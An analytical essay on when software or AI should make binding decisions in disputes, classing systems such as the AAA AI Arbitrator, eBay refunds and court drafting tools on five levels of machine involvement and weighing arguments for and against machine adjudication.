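# When Software or AI Should Make Binding Decisions in Disputes

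## What it means for a machine to decide a dispute

Automated dispute resolution is the use of software to settle disagreements between people, companies or public bodies. Some software does clerical work, such as collecting evidence or passing messages between the parties, and some produces the outcome. Online marketplaces such as eBay have closed small disputes this way for years, and the American Arbitration Association, a large provider of private adjudication, now offers an AI Arbitrator.

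A machine decides a dispute when it has the power to settle the facts, apply the rules and decide the outcome for the parties. Whoever holds that power is the adjudicator. The adjudicator can be a judge, an arbitrator, a tribunal member, a platform employee or a machine.

### How disputes end, and what makes the outcome binding

In a negotiation, the parties talk to each other and nobody else has a say. In a mediation, a neutral person helps them towards an agreement, but they remain free to walk away. Arbitration is private adjudication in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator decide, and courts will normally enforce the decision, called an award. Expert determination is similar, but a specialist answers a narrow question, such as the value of a building. According to the law firm Travers Smith's article *Is AI justice on the way?*, the arbitrator's award and the expert's answer usually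 bind the parties and leave little room for appeal, while a mediator's suggestions are not binding.

A judge's authority to issue a judgment does not depend on the defendant's consent. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that a judge also may not refuse to decide a case because it is unclear, even where the law has a gap.

A binding decision is an outcome that the parties must obey, or that takes effect without their agreement, unless someone overturns it. Its force can come from a statute, as with a court judgment, or from a contract, as with a signed settlement or an agreement to arbitrate. It can also come from control of the money or the account. A platform that holds a buyer's payment can send it back, and a seller who objects then has to sue. The refund takes effect whether or not the platform had the right to make it, and the seller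 may decide that a small sum isn't worth a lawsuit.

Tenancy deposit disputes in England combine all of these. The law requires a landlord who takes a cash deposit to protect it in a government-authorised scheme within 30 days. *Tenancy deposit disputes explained*, a guide from the scheme mydeposits, describes a process that encourages the parties to agree before formal adjudication. If the adjudicator finds for the tenant and the landlord does not hand over the money, the scheme can recover it from the landlord, according to Landlord Law Blog.

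### One carpet, five levels of machine involvement

In an invented example, a deposit scheme holds £400 of a tenant's deposit, which the landlord refuses to release because of a stained carpet. A new carpet costs £400 and should last ten years, and this one was five years old when the tenancy ended. The landlord says the stain is red wine. The tenant says a leaking radiator caused it, and she has a text message she sent to report the leak.

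In a real scheme, the landlord would start at a disadvantage. Landlord Law Blog explains that the deposit is the tenant's money, so the landlord has to prove his claim, and that the adjudicator works from the evidence the parties send in and does not visit the property.

Writers classify machine involvement differently. Abbott (2024) places AI in dispute resolution on a "loose spectrum" that begins with tools that support or advise a human neutral. Searson (2024), in *Embracing the Inevitable*, separates supportive AI, which a mediator uses, from substitutive AI, which takes over the mediator's essential functions. In the carpet dispute, the landlord's and the tenant's positions change at several points between those two categories, so this section uses five levels instead.

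1. The software informs. It shows both parties that landlords with similar evidence have usually recovered about £200. The landlord may lower his claim and the tenant may raise her offer, but either can ignore the figure, and if they fail to agree a person decides. Lodder and Zeleznikow put this step first in their three-step model of online dispute resolution: the parties learn the likely result of failed talks before they start bargaining.

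2. The software proposes an outcome. Each party gets an offer of £200 and can accept or refuse it. If both accept, they have made a contract. If either refuses, the dispute goes to a human adjudicator. Family Winner, a divorce program that Searson describes, works on this pattern. Each spouse enters the property in dispute and what each item is worth to them, and the program suggests a division that they may reject.

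3. The software drafts a decision that a person signs. Landlord and tenant have now lost their veto. What they get in exchange is a named adjudicator who can change the draft. The tenant's case depends on whether that adjudicator opens the text message or only reads the draft's account of it.

4. The software decides, subject to appeal to a person. The scheme pays £200 to each party, perhaps within minutes, and nobody has looked at the file. If the tenant thinks she owes nothing, she has to notice the decision, understand it and appeal in time. So does the landlord if he still wants the full £400.

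5. The software decides finally. Both parties get their money quickly and know that the matter is over. If the software overlooked the radiator, the tenant has nobody in the scheme to tell. A court might still be able to intervene, depending on the law that governs the scheme.

The largest change for the parties comes when software goes from drafting decisions to making appealable ones. Under the first three levels, if a tenant does nothing, a person is still responsible for her case. An appealable decision by software takes effect by itself, so it becomes final in practice if she does not appeal. Some people who do not appeal will have been wrong to accept the decision.

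These levels also separate two terms that people often confuse. A machine-assisted decision is made by a person who used software for research, summary, advice or a draft. A machine-made decision is binding and takes effect without a person having judged the case. The signed draft can be either. It is machine-assisted if the adjudicator reads the submissions and forms a view, and machine-made if she signs without opening the file, which is a known weakness of human sign-off.

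A proposal can turn into a decision in the same way. Suppose the scheme's rules treat silence for fourteen days as acceptance. The screen still shows a proposal, but the £200 split can now take effect without the tenant's actual agreement, which makes it an appealable decision. The effect of a party doing nothing is usually a better guide to the level than the label on the button.

The two lower levels still matter, because many deposit disputes never need an adjudicator. The Tenancy Deposit Scheme (TDS), one of the authorised English schemes, reported that 42% of disputes in its early resolution service settled without adjudication in 2024/25, according to Property118's *Tenancy Deposit Scheme claims it is helping landlords and tenants* (2026). Software that informs or proposes can work on those cases without deciding them.

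### Three kinds of system

The level describes only how much power the software has. The method it uses to arrive at "£200" determines which parts of the tenant's story can affect the result.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote out in advance. For the carpet, the rule might multiply the replacement cost by the share of its life that remained:

£400 × (10 − 5) / 10 = £200

The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check the calculation. But the system can use only the facts its designers included. If the form asks only for price, age and expected life, the system can't take a leaking radiator into account. The designers could add questions about leaks, who reported them and when, but tenants will keep having problems that nobody listed.

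The people who write the rules therefore take over part of the adjudicator's job. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom*, Morrison asks whether courts that used a "robojudge", her word for a machine that takes in facts and produces a binding legal result, would merely be swapping judges for programmers. This worry applies well to rule-based systems but less well to the other two kinds, because nobody writes down the rule that produces a given answer in those systems.

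Developers train a statistical model on past outcomes by giving it several thousand old carpet disputes, each reduced to a list of factors such as the sum claimed, the carpet's age, and whether the landlord supplied photographs from the start of the tenancy. The model uses patterns in those cases to estimate how disputes like the current one were decided. Searson also describes Split-Up, an older divorce program that examines 94 factors and suggests an outcome based on previous cases with similar facts.

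Such a model can find patterns that no rule-writer thought of, but it can also repeat the bad habits of past adjudicators, because it learns only from their decisions. It can take the text message into account only if somebody recorded messages of that kind as a factor in the old cases.

A predictive model's output is also hard to defend as a binding decision. Suppose a landlord claims £200 for a spoiled carpet, and the model gives the landlord a 70% chance of winning the full amount and a 30% chance of winning nothing. The expected award is 0.7 × £200 = £140. That is a sensible figure for two people deciding whether to settle, but no account of the facts leads to it. Either the tenant spoiled the carpet and owes £200, or the landlord has not proved that she did and she owes nothing.

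A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text. It can read submissions and write answers, including reasoned decisions. Of the three systems, only an LLM can read the tenant's message as she wrote it, connect a reported leak with the cause of a stain, and explain the result in sentences she can argue with. It can consider a detail about radiators without a dedicated form field.

An LLM cannot find out whether the radiator leaked. Linna and Linna observe that further training on legal texts does not help a model establish whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. They add that open terms such as "reasonableness" call for judgment, and that a system that decides on weak evidence without correctly applying the burden of proof skips a basic part of fair procedure. If the wine story and the radiator story are equally believable, the landlord loses, because he had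 to prove his claim. An LLM that splits the money evenly in that case gets the law wrong, even though the result looks fair.

A human deposit adjudicator works from the same photographs and messages as an LLM and doesn't inspect the carpet in person, so the human advantage is smaller than it would be in a trial with live witnesses. Measuring how often LLMs get such cases right requires testing, because anecdotes can't settle the question. Searson reports that the mediator Myer Sankary used ChatGPT in the background of a landlord and tenant dispute, where it recommended $275,000 and the parties settled at $270,000 without it. That is one case, and a settlement shows what the parties would accept, which may differ from what they were legally entitled to.

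Designers can combine the three. An LLM might read the submissions and fill in the form, after which a fixed rule does the arithmetic. Anyone can inspect the rule, but this offers limited reassurance because the landlord and the tenant disagree about wine and water, not the arithmetic. The LLM settles that disagreement, so it does most of the deciding.

### The "fourth party"

The field of online dispute resolution grew up around disputes on the early commercial internet. Its first experiments used human mediators who worked over a network instead of across a table, as Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2014) recount in *Digital Justice*. In their 2001 book on the subject, Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called the technology the "fourth party", counting the disputants as the first two parties and the human neutral as the third.

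The "fourth party" metaphor suggests an assistant, which is often accurate. Rainey (2014), in *Third-Party Ethics in the Age of the Fourth Party*, lists in general terms what a human third party does: help the parties communicate, help them handle information, and manage the group's dynamics. Technology offers new ways to do each of these. Rainey considers the fourth party present even when a mediator only shares a document online.

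The fourth party had been described as an assistant to the third party, but *Designing Ethical Online Dispute Resolution Systems* (Wing, Martinez and colleagues, 2021), which Katsh co-wrote, describes it as shaping how people negotiate resolutions "with or without a third party". *The Vanishing Third Party* (2025), an article from the University of Haifa on the same development, calls for theory and research on what happens when software takes over processes that relied on people.

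Searson reports an argument that AI may already act as the third party, rather than the fourth, when it resolves a dispute without human intervention, and also when it handles intake, summarising the conflict and suggesting solutions for a human mediator. The first claim is right if the software settles the facts and fixes an outcome the parties did not choose. The second is too broad as a general rule. A summary gives the software no power over the result as long as the human can check it against the original evidence and does. But if an adjudicator reads only the summary, and it leaves out the tenant's text message, the software has settled the central fact of the case.

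Software can also close a dispute without acting as a third party. In blind bidding, which appears in Kluwer Mediation Blog's *From ADR to ODR can technology shape the future of mediation practice* (2012), a formula calculates the settlement and no human neutral takes part. If the landlord secretly enters £180 as the least he will take and the tenant enters £220 as the most she will pay, a midpoint formula would settle the dispute at £200. The software finds no facts and applies no law, since it only calculates a price from the parties' own bids. The absence of human intervention is therefore poor evidence that a machine has judged the dispute.

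### An imagined deposit scheme

An example with invented figures can illustrate the effect of moving a scheme from one level to another. A tenancy-deposit scheme decides 10,000 disputes a year, with £400 at stake on average and a ten-week wait for a human decision.

On these figures, the scheme decides disputes worth £4 million a year. With about 192 disputes a week and a ten-week wait, some 1,920 disputes are pending at any moment, and roughly £770,000 is awaiting a decision. Each percentage point in the error rate means 100 disputes decided wrongly each year.

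Real waits can be shorter than the imagined scheme's ten weeks. At mydeposits, the custodial scheme resolved disputes in an average of 15 days in July 2025, according to Property Reporter's *Nine in ten tenants reclaim deposits, mydeposits data shows* (2025). Its insured scheme took 55 days that month, which Landlord Today's *Vast majority of tenants get back most or all of deposits* (2025) breaks down into 41 days for assessing the case and 14 for adjudication. An instant machine adjudicator would have removed at most those 14 days. If the imagined scheme's ten weeks divide in similar proportions, having a machine decide would cut the wait by about two and a half weeks. Any further reduction would have to come from handling the file faster before the decision.

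## Finding out who really decides in systems now in use

A system's name and its provider's description can both be poor guides to its level. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) calls its product an AI Arbitrator but insists that a human arbitrator decides every case. The software neither decides alone, as the name suggests, nor gives only clerical help, as the AAA's statement suggests. Five questions, answered from a system's procedural rules and by people who have used it, are a more reliable guide.

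1. Who finds the facts? In the carpet dispute, someone has to choose between the wine and the radiator. It helps to ask what that person had open on the desk: the evidence itself, or only a summary.

2. Who applies the rule? It may be a formula, a model or a person, and it need not be whoever found the facts.

3. Who can change the result, and on what grounds? A power to correct typing errors is worth little to a tenant who says the decision is wrong.

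4. How long does that person have? A deadline in days says less than the number of minutes per case. Suppose the imagined deposit scheme had two people to sign its 10,000 drafts a year, each working 1,600 hours. They would have about 19 minutes for each dispute, including the photographs.

5. What happens if nobody acts?

The last answer mostly determines the system's level. If nothing binding happens, the system is at level 1 when it only informs the parties and at level 2 when it makes them an offer. If the case waits for a signature, the system is at level 3. If the outcome takes effect by itself, the system is at level 4 when a person can still reverse it on the merits, and at level 5 when nobody in the scheme can.

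The other four answers help check whether the level is accurate, since a person may have signed a decision that a machine made. If people find the facts and apply the rule, and software only transfers the money, the system belongs on none of the five levels.

Rules and contracts are better evidence than a product page, since a court may hold the parties to them. Logs showing how long reviewers kept a file open and how many drafts they changed would be better still, if the provider will release them. Many systems have several stages at different levels, so anyone examining a system has to ask the questions about each stage.

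### The AI Arbitrator, from filing to signature

The AAA opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. It has since added commercial disputes. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the product as the first tool a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards.

In a hypothetical dispute, a subcontractor wants $40,000 for extra drywall work. The contractor says it never approved the work. The subcontractor has an email in which the site manager wrote "go ahead", and the two companies disagree about what he was talking about.

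Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files online with a short account of the dispute, the sum it wants, a copy of the arbitration clause and its agreement to these particular rules. It pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's administrative fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has ten business days to agree and send a brief response. If it declines, and the contract already calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary procedure and the subcontractor gets its $2,500 back. The fee is otherwise nonrefundable. A counterclaim costs another $2,500.

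The February 2026 version of the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* starts the timetable only once the respondent agrees to arbitrate under the rules, so the natural reading is that a contractor that ignores the notice stays out. If the contractor agrees and then files nothing more, the case goes ahead anyway. The first version (2025) started the timetable once the respondent had answered or the deadline for answering had passed. A reader could have taken that to mean that silence was enough to bring the contractor in.

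Next, the subcontractor has ten business days to submit its arguments and evidence in writing, the contractor has ten to answer, and the subcontractor has ten to reply. If there is a counterclaim, the contractor gets a final ten business days. Each side can ask for one extension of five business days per round. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only these submissions.

As the claimant uploads each exhibit and legal authority, the AI writes an editable description of it, and it later summarizes the whole case, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page lists the claims, the positions, the key issues and a timeline as parts of the summary. The parties can comment on all of this, and their comments go to the human arbitrator. In the drywall case, the subcontractor could object here that the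 summary mentions the site manager's email but leaves out the words "go ahead". A party without a lawyer may not notice the omission or see why it matters.

The AI selects the human arbitrator from the AAA's national roster. The arbitrator must disclose anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality. Either party may object for bias, lack of independence, lack of diligence or another disqualifying reason. If the AAA disqualifies the arbitrator, the AI appoints another. It is odd for software to choose the person who will supervise it, although the rules give the AAA the final say on disqualification.

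The human arbitrator can steer the award twice before the AI drafts it, first by reviewing and editing the AI's summaries of the key issues, and then by commenting on its analysis of them. The AI then writes a proposed award with brief reasons. The award can include damages, lawyers' fees and a division of the costs, and the human may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. *Arbitration* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, describes the human as directing the AI to produce the analysis and the draft.

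The parties can correct the AI's description of their case, but they don't see its analysis or its draft award, so they can't correct its reasoning. When the signed award arrives, they can't tell how much of the draft the arbitrator changed.

The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. After that, the parties have ten business days to ask for corrections, but only for clerical, typographical or calculation errors. If the arbitrator misread the email, the subcontractor can't reopen the point inside the scheme. By using the rules, both companies have also agreed that a court may enter judgment on the award.

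### Placing it on the levels

The AI finds the facts and applies the law first, but the human arbitrator makes the final decision on both. The human can change anything before signing the award, but almost nothing afterwards. If the human does nothing, there is no award. This puts the AI Arbitrator at level 3.

The rules also let the parties agree at the start on a non-binding award. The software and workflow would be the same, but the signed document would be advice. The AAA's Resolution Simulator is even further from a binding decision. It takes one party's submission and returns a simulated decision, using the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). A company that runs it before deciding whether to sue is using it at level 1. The level therefore depends on the procedure, and a provider can change it without changing the code.

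Placing the AI Arbitrator at level 3 doesn't settle whether its awards are machine-assisted or machine-made, and the AAA's own documents support both readings. According to its web page, only the human arbitrator decides the case. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to "have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The first version of that clause lacked the words "revising as needed". Adding them changed the parties' consent but not the human arbitrator's power, because both versions let the human rewrite any part of the draft.

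Gowling WLG, another law firm, asks how much discretion the human arbitrator has over the draft. On paper, the rules give the arbitrator complete discretion and require diligence and good faith. But they don't expressly require the arbitrator to open the exhibits or spend a minimum amount of time on the file. An arbitrator has judged the case if they read the email, the contract and both briefs and then used the draft as a starting point, but not if they only checked that the draft reads well.

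Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, argues that the human must actively edit the machine's reasoning. He says the job has changed from deciding a case afresh to criticising an existing analysis. Researchers have studied how well people do that job. It also matters legally, because a Canadian decision has set aside an award for overreliance on AI, as Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports.

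aiADR, a Canadian platform launched in August 2026, is harder to classify. Its provider, the arbitration and mediation company ADR Chambers (2026), announced that the platform identifies the issues, makes legal and factual findings and "reaches a decision". A human arbitrator then reviews the award to confirm that the reasoning is sound. The parties receive the award only after this review, so aiADR is also at level 3. But sound reasoning can start from a false fact. If the reviewer checks only the reasoning and not the evidence, the software has decided the case. ADR Chambers doesn't say in the announcement whether the reviewer can rewrite the award or what the reviewer reads. A company considering aiADR should ask about both.

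### What the AAA has published about its results

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) describes the training set as more than 1,500 construction awards, refined with examples labelled by experts. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), written by two construction lawyers, puts it at about 1,400 cases decided on documents alone. The two figures may count different things. An award shows how an arbitrator resolved a dispute but not whether the arbitrator was right, so the size of the set is weak evidence of accuracy.

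It is also unclear how large a claim the AI Arbitrator will take, since the rules set no maximum. According to an alert for clients in Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the product is limited to "low value" construction cases, but the alert gives no figure. Er calls the claims low to mid-value. In September 2025 the AAA promised to add higher-value claims during 2026, which implies some initial limit, but it didn't name one. The closest available figure comes from the AAA's ordinary procedures. In 2024, claims under $25,000 were decided on documents by default, according to a guide by IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver. That threshold determines when a case needs no hearing, and the AI rules don't adopt it.

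The $2,500 fee makes the service impractical for very small claims, though. It is about 6% of the subcontractor's $40,000, but half of a $5,000 claim. It may well be cheap for construction arbitration, since the arbitrator's flat rate alone was $1,750 in 2024 under the AAA's fast-track construction procedure, according to IAALS. But it is several times the value of a £400 tenancy deposit. To serve disputes of that size, a provider would have to cut the human's time, which is what keeps the AI Arbitrator at level 3.

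The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims time savings of 20–25%. Its launch fact sheet, *AI Arbitrator* (2025), claimed cost savings of "35% or greater", and its product page advertised 35–45% in December 2026. All of these are the AAA's own figures. The fact sheet attributed its figures to "early testing" and didn't explain what the comparison included. Lawyers are often a party's largest expense in an arbitration, so it matters a great deal whether the 35% covers their fees.

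Another reason for caution is that the percentages published at launch can't have come from completed cases. Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of March 2026, the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. The product page now attributes the same percentages to "early results" instead of early testing. It shows them beside a description that covers both commercial and construction cases, but an answer further down the page limits them to construction disputes.

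That page lists the prizes the product has won, but in December 2026 it did not give the number of cases filed or awards issued. Without that number and the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, an outsider can't tell whether the AI Arbitrator works in practice as it is supposed to.

If both sides use every day the rules allow and nobody files a counterclaim, the response and the three rounds of submissions take 40 business days. Comments on the summaries add more time, and the award then takes up to five business days. Most of this time goes to the parties, and a faster draft shortens only the end of the process, as with the deposit scheme. Tight deadlines for the parties could save more time, and they would work just as well if a human arbitrator wrote the whole award.

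### Platforms that control the money

When an eBay buyer reports that an item never arrived or doesn't match its description, the software shows the buyer and seller their options, such as a refund or a return, and gives the seller a few days to respond. Many disputes end by agreement at this stage, at level 1 or 2. If a dispute doesn't, the buyer or seller can ask eBay to step in, and eBay can refund the buyer and recover the money from the seller.

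The level of that later stage varies from case to case. An employee who looks at the photographs and decides is a human adjudicator. If the software grants the refund because the seller never replied, and the seller can appeal to an employee, the decision is at level 4.

The figures often quoted for eBay's dispute resolution are about fifteen years old and are not a reliable measure of its caseload today. Books and articles on online dispute resolution say that eBay resolves 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. That claim goes back to Colin Rule, who directed online dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, so it comes from inside the business and describes the volume of that period.

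"Without human intervention" means that no employee took part. The buyer and seller did take part, and in many cases they settled the matter themselves after the software showed them the options. The 90% combines those settlements with refunds that the software imposed, so even when the figure was current, the software decided fewer than 54 million cases a year. Only a breakdown would show how many cases were at level 4. The remaining 10%, taken at face value, would have left six million disputes a year for staff.

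Kleros, a dispute resolution scheme that runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls), reverses the division of labour. The parties to a deal lock their money in a smart contract, a program that pays out when a stated condition is met. If they have a dispute, the scheme picks jurors at random from people who have deposited its token. The jurors review the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority earn money, and those who vote against it lose some of their deposit. A party who disagrees with the result can pay for an appeal to a larger jury. When the appeals are over, the contract pays the winner.

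In Kleros, code carries out the result, so no bank or bailiff can delay it, but people find the facts and apply the rule. Kleros therefore falls outside the five levels, even though its outcomes take effect more automatically than those of any other system here. There are serious doubts about whether jurors who are paid to agree with one another will judge a case on its merits, but those doubts concern human adjudicators and their incentives.

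### Courts

A judge's ruling has no force until the judge issues it, so software that drafts rulings for judges is at level 3 at most. One example is Learned Hand, software that summarises filings and prepares drafts for judges and their staff. Courts in Los Angeles were using it in 2026.

Judges have long signed drafts written by law clerks, and signing one written by Learned Hand is similar. One difference is that a judge can ask the clerk, who has read the file, why a witness statement is missing from the draft, and can learn over the years which clerks are careful. With Learned Hand, the judge or a clerk can instead check the draft against the filings behind it, and if they do, the ruling is machine-assisted.

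China has gone further than most countries in putting software into its courts. In a December 2022 opinion, its Supreme People's Court stated that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place. AI output serves only as a reference, the judge remains responsible for the judgment, and people using the courts may decline AI assistance. On the five questions, then, a judge finds the facts, applies the law and can change everything.

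Chinese courts use software to find similar cases and to prepare documents, and some have systems that warn when a draft judgment departs from the outcomes of earlier cases. The judge may ignore the warning, but if superiors can see it, only judges who disagree with the software have to explain themselves. The 2022 rule governs who signs the judgment, but it has less effect on the consequences a judge faces for disagreeing. The third question should therefore cover both who can change the result and what happens to people who do.

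Abu Dhabi announced an AI judicial platform in July 2026. The announcement alone isn't enough to place the system on any level, because "platform" can mean anything from electronic filing to automatic judgments. Placing it requires knowing whether a named judge has to sign each ruling before it takes effect, and whether a litigant who does nothing is bound by the software's output. Until both facts can be established from the procedural rules or actual cases, it would be a mistake to cite Abu Dhabi as an example of software deciding cases.

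The story of Estonia's "robot judge" shows how such a mistake spreads. In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the government's chief data officer to design an AI that would decide small claims under €7,000, and that a human judge would hear any appeal. That would have made it a level 4 system in a national court. Articles and conference talks repeated the story for years, sometimes as if the system were already in use. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that it had no such project and no ambition to replace judges, and that it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps in the courts. Estonia therefore provides no evidence about how well a robot judge performs.

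| System | Who finds the facts and applies the rule | What happens if nobody acts | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA Resolution Simulator | Software, from one party's submission | Nothing | 1 |
| eBay, while buyer and seller negotiate | Buyer and seller, with options from the software | The dispute stays open until someone asks eBay to step in | 1 or 2 |
| eBay, automatic refund | Software | The refund stands unless the seller appeals | 4 |
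| AAA AI Arbitrator | AI first, then a human arbitrator | No award | 3 |
| aiADR | AI; a human arbitrator checks the reasoning | No award | 3, but machine-made if the reviewer never opens the evidence |
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | The judge, with summaries and drafts from the software | No ruling | 3 |
| Chinese courts under the 2022 rule | The judge, with drafts and warnings from the software | No judgment | 3 at most |
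| Abu Dhabi's platform | Depends on the procedural rules | Depends on the procedural rules | Not placed |
| Kleros | Human jurors | The contract pays according to the jurors' vote | None: code only carries out the result |
| Estonia's "robot judge" | No such system | No such system | None |

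## Arguments for and against giving a machine the final word

Of the systems now in use, eBay's automatic refund comes closest to giving a machine the final word. Courts and arbitration providers stop at level 3, so the debate is mostly about a power they have not yet given to machines.

A machine has the final word at level 5, and in practice at level 4 whenever the losing party doesn't appeal. An argument against level 5 may be much weaker against level 4, because being able to appeal to a person addresses several of the objections.

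### Judging a machine by its output

The American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, asks what would follow if software could write legal briefs that beat those of human lawyers. He concludes that the same software could serve as a judge. His argument has three premises:

1. People need sound decisions and reasons from a judge, and it doesn't matter what process produces them.
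2. The best practical measure of a sound legal decision is whether it persuades expert evaluators who don't know who wrote it.
3. A substitute only has to match the average of the people it would replace.

If software persuades the evaluators at least as often as average human judges do, courts should accept it as a judge.

Volokh calls the competition the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker who raced a steam drill in an American folk song. The software and, say, ten average judges write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of retired judges grades the opinions without knowing who wrote them. John Henry beat the drill, but the railway could not have hired a whole crew of men like him, so Volokh compares the software with average judges.

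The software can also use persuasiveness to choose a result. For each possible result, it writes the most persuasive opinion it can and predicts how persuasive that opinion would be. It then picks the result whose opinion has the highest predicted score. In the carpet dispute, it might draft one opinion awarding the landlord £200 and another awarding him nothing, predict scores of 0.55 and 0.70, and issue the second.

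For questions of fact, Volokh proposes a different test. The software and several experienced judges study recorded testimony and documents from cases in which the organisers know what happened, perhaps because decisive evidence came to light later. The software and the judges are scored on how often they find the truth. He concedes that such cases are not typical of all factual disputes. A deposit scheme would need this second test more than the first, since the dispute between the landlord and the tenant over wine and water is about facts.

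Volokh would have the software draft opinions for judges to check before giving it the final word. If judges almost never had to revise a draft, the court could stop checking each one and rely on a general assessment of the software, much as a law firm does when it makes an associate a partner. He expects this to happen first in arbitration, because the parties can agree to it. A consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, and approve the software if it passed.

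Judges may leave drafts alone because the drafts are good or because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. The revision rate would be low in either case, so only the blind test can justify the promotion.

Even the blind test depends on the second premise, which is open to doubt. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, says in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025) that in experiments in some jurisdictions, machines gave equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. If that is typical, the two carpet opinions will get nearly equal scores, and small differences in drafting will determine the result. Volokh answers that evaluators who are truly persuaded have concluded that the decision is right, and that nobody has a better way of choosing human judges. This is a fair answer where the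 law is unclear, provided that the evaluators also read the best opinion for the other side.

The third premise does not account for the pattern of errors. Software could match the average adjudicator overall and still wrongly decide every case that involves a leaking radiator. One system will tend to repeat the same mistake on similar facts, whereas different human adjudicators make different mistakes. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, also criticise the habit of justifying machines by pointing to human flaws. They argue that such comparisons leave out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people.

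### A right to a good machine

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) looks for a general justification for such a right and doesn't find one. His first premise is that machines will often make fewer errors than people on tasks both can perform. His second is that a person's other interests, such as being heard and being treated as an individual, either don't require a human adjudicator or can be better protected in other ways. He tentatively concludes that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" might serve people better than a right to a human one.

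Huq uses "well-calibrated" to mean, at a minimum, that the machine doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets common industry standards. Statisticians use the word more narrowly. They call a model well calibrated if, for example, events that it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

The evidence for the first premise comes mainly from predictions in criminal justice. Huq cites research by Richard Berk and colleagues on defendants in domestic violence cases. They estimated that the share of released defendants who reoffended could fall from 20% to 10% if a model's forecasts replaced the judges' decisions. Huq acknowledges that other researchers dispute that anyone can predict individual violence at all. Forecasting violence is also a different task from establishing a past fact, such as who stained a carpet.

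Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to discuss the difference between inferring a fact from statistics and observing it. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is. A friend sees that it is blue. Both beliefs may be true, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been red. A model that rules against a tenant because most tenants with similar stains have lost relies on statistics, as the owner does. Huq argues that the difference matters mainly for deterrence, which is the state's interest and not the individual's. This argument is stronger for bail than for tenancy deposits, because the tenant has a direct interest in a finding about her own carpet.

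Huq also limits his argument in a way that people who cite it to support AI judges can easily miss. He is writing about decisions that the state makes in large numbers and has plenty of past data on, such as welfare and bail. He excludes decisions with an ethical or normative element, which he thinks many questions in civil and criminal adjudication have. Even a dispute about a carpet can depend on what counts as fair wear and tear. Large language models can now give a reasoned answer to that question, which the predictive tools of 2020 could not, but Huq's article gives no reason to trust the answer.

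A right to a good machine would also be hard for a tenant to use, because she can't judge the quality of the training data herself and would depend on how well an auditor checked it. A right to a human decision would be easier to use, since she can ask whether a person decided her case and get a yes or no.

Others accept Huq's criticism but draw different conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* favours a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adam-Prassl agrees that the existing European right has failed to guarantee accuracy or protect dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency by means other than a human in the loop.

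### People who get no decision at all

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, argues in his 2019 book *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* that more people have access to the internet than to justice. He wants reformers to compare new kinds of court with what people can get today rather than with an ideal. Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who now heads the American Arbitration Association, makes a similar case for AI on behalf of people and small businesses that cannot afford the present system. Her organisation sells the AI Arbitrator, so she has a stake in the answer. The fee is $2,500, which shows that using AI doesn't by itself make a service affordable.

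The access argument begins with the many people who have good claims but never get a decision because human adjudication is too slow or expensive for them. If a machine could decide those claims quickly and almost as accurately as a human, and if a slightly less reliable decision is better than none, then the machine should decide them.

Some invented figures show how strong this argument can be. Suppose 10,000 tenants have a good claim to their deposit. If 30% of them use a slow human process that is right 94% of the time, 2,820 get what they are owed. If 60% use a fast machine that is right 92% of the time, 5,520 get it. The last column shows the result if the original 3,000 stayed with the human process and only the newcomers used the machine.

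| Tenants with a good claim | Human process | Machine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the scheme | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Get what they are owed | 2,820 | 5,520 | 5,580 |
| Get a wrong decision | 180 | 480 | 420 |
| Never use the scheme | 7,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Replacing people with the machine helps 2,700 more tenants but produces 300 more wrong decisions. Of those, 240 affect tenants who would not have used the human process. They would have received nothing without the machine, but a binding refusal may now stop them from suing. The other 60 come from the 3,000 tenants who would have used the human process anyway, because the machine gets 240 of their cases wrong, compared with 180 under the human process.

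New claimants can accept the risk of a less accurate decision for themselves by choosing to claim, but they can't accept it for the tenants who already had a more accurate process. A legislature has a better right to accept it for those tenants, because it answers to both groups and already accepts simpler procedures in small claims to keep costs down. A scheme's operator has a much weaker right, because it benefits from saving the adjudicators' salaries.

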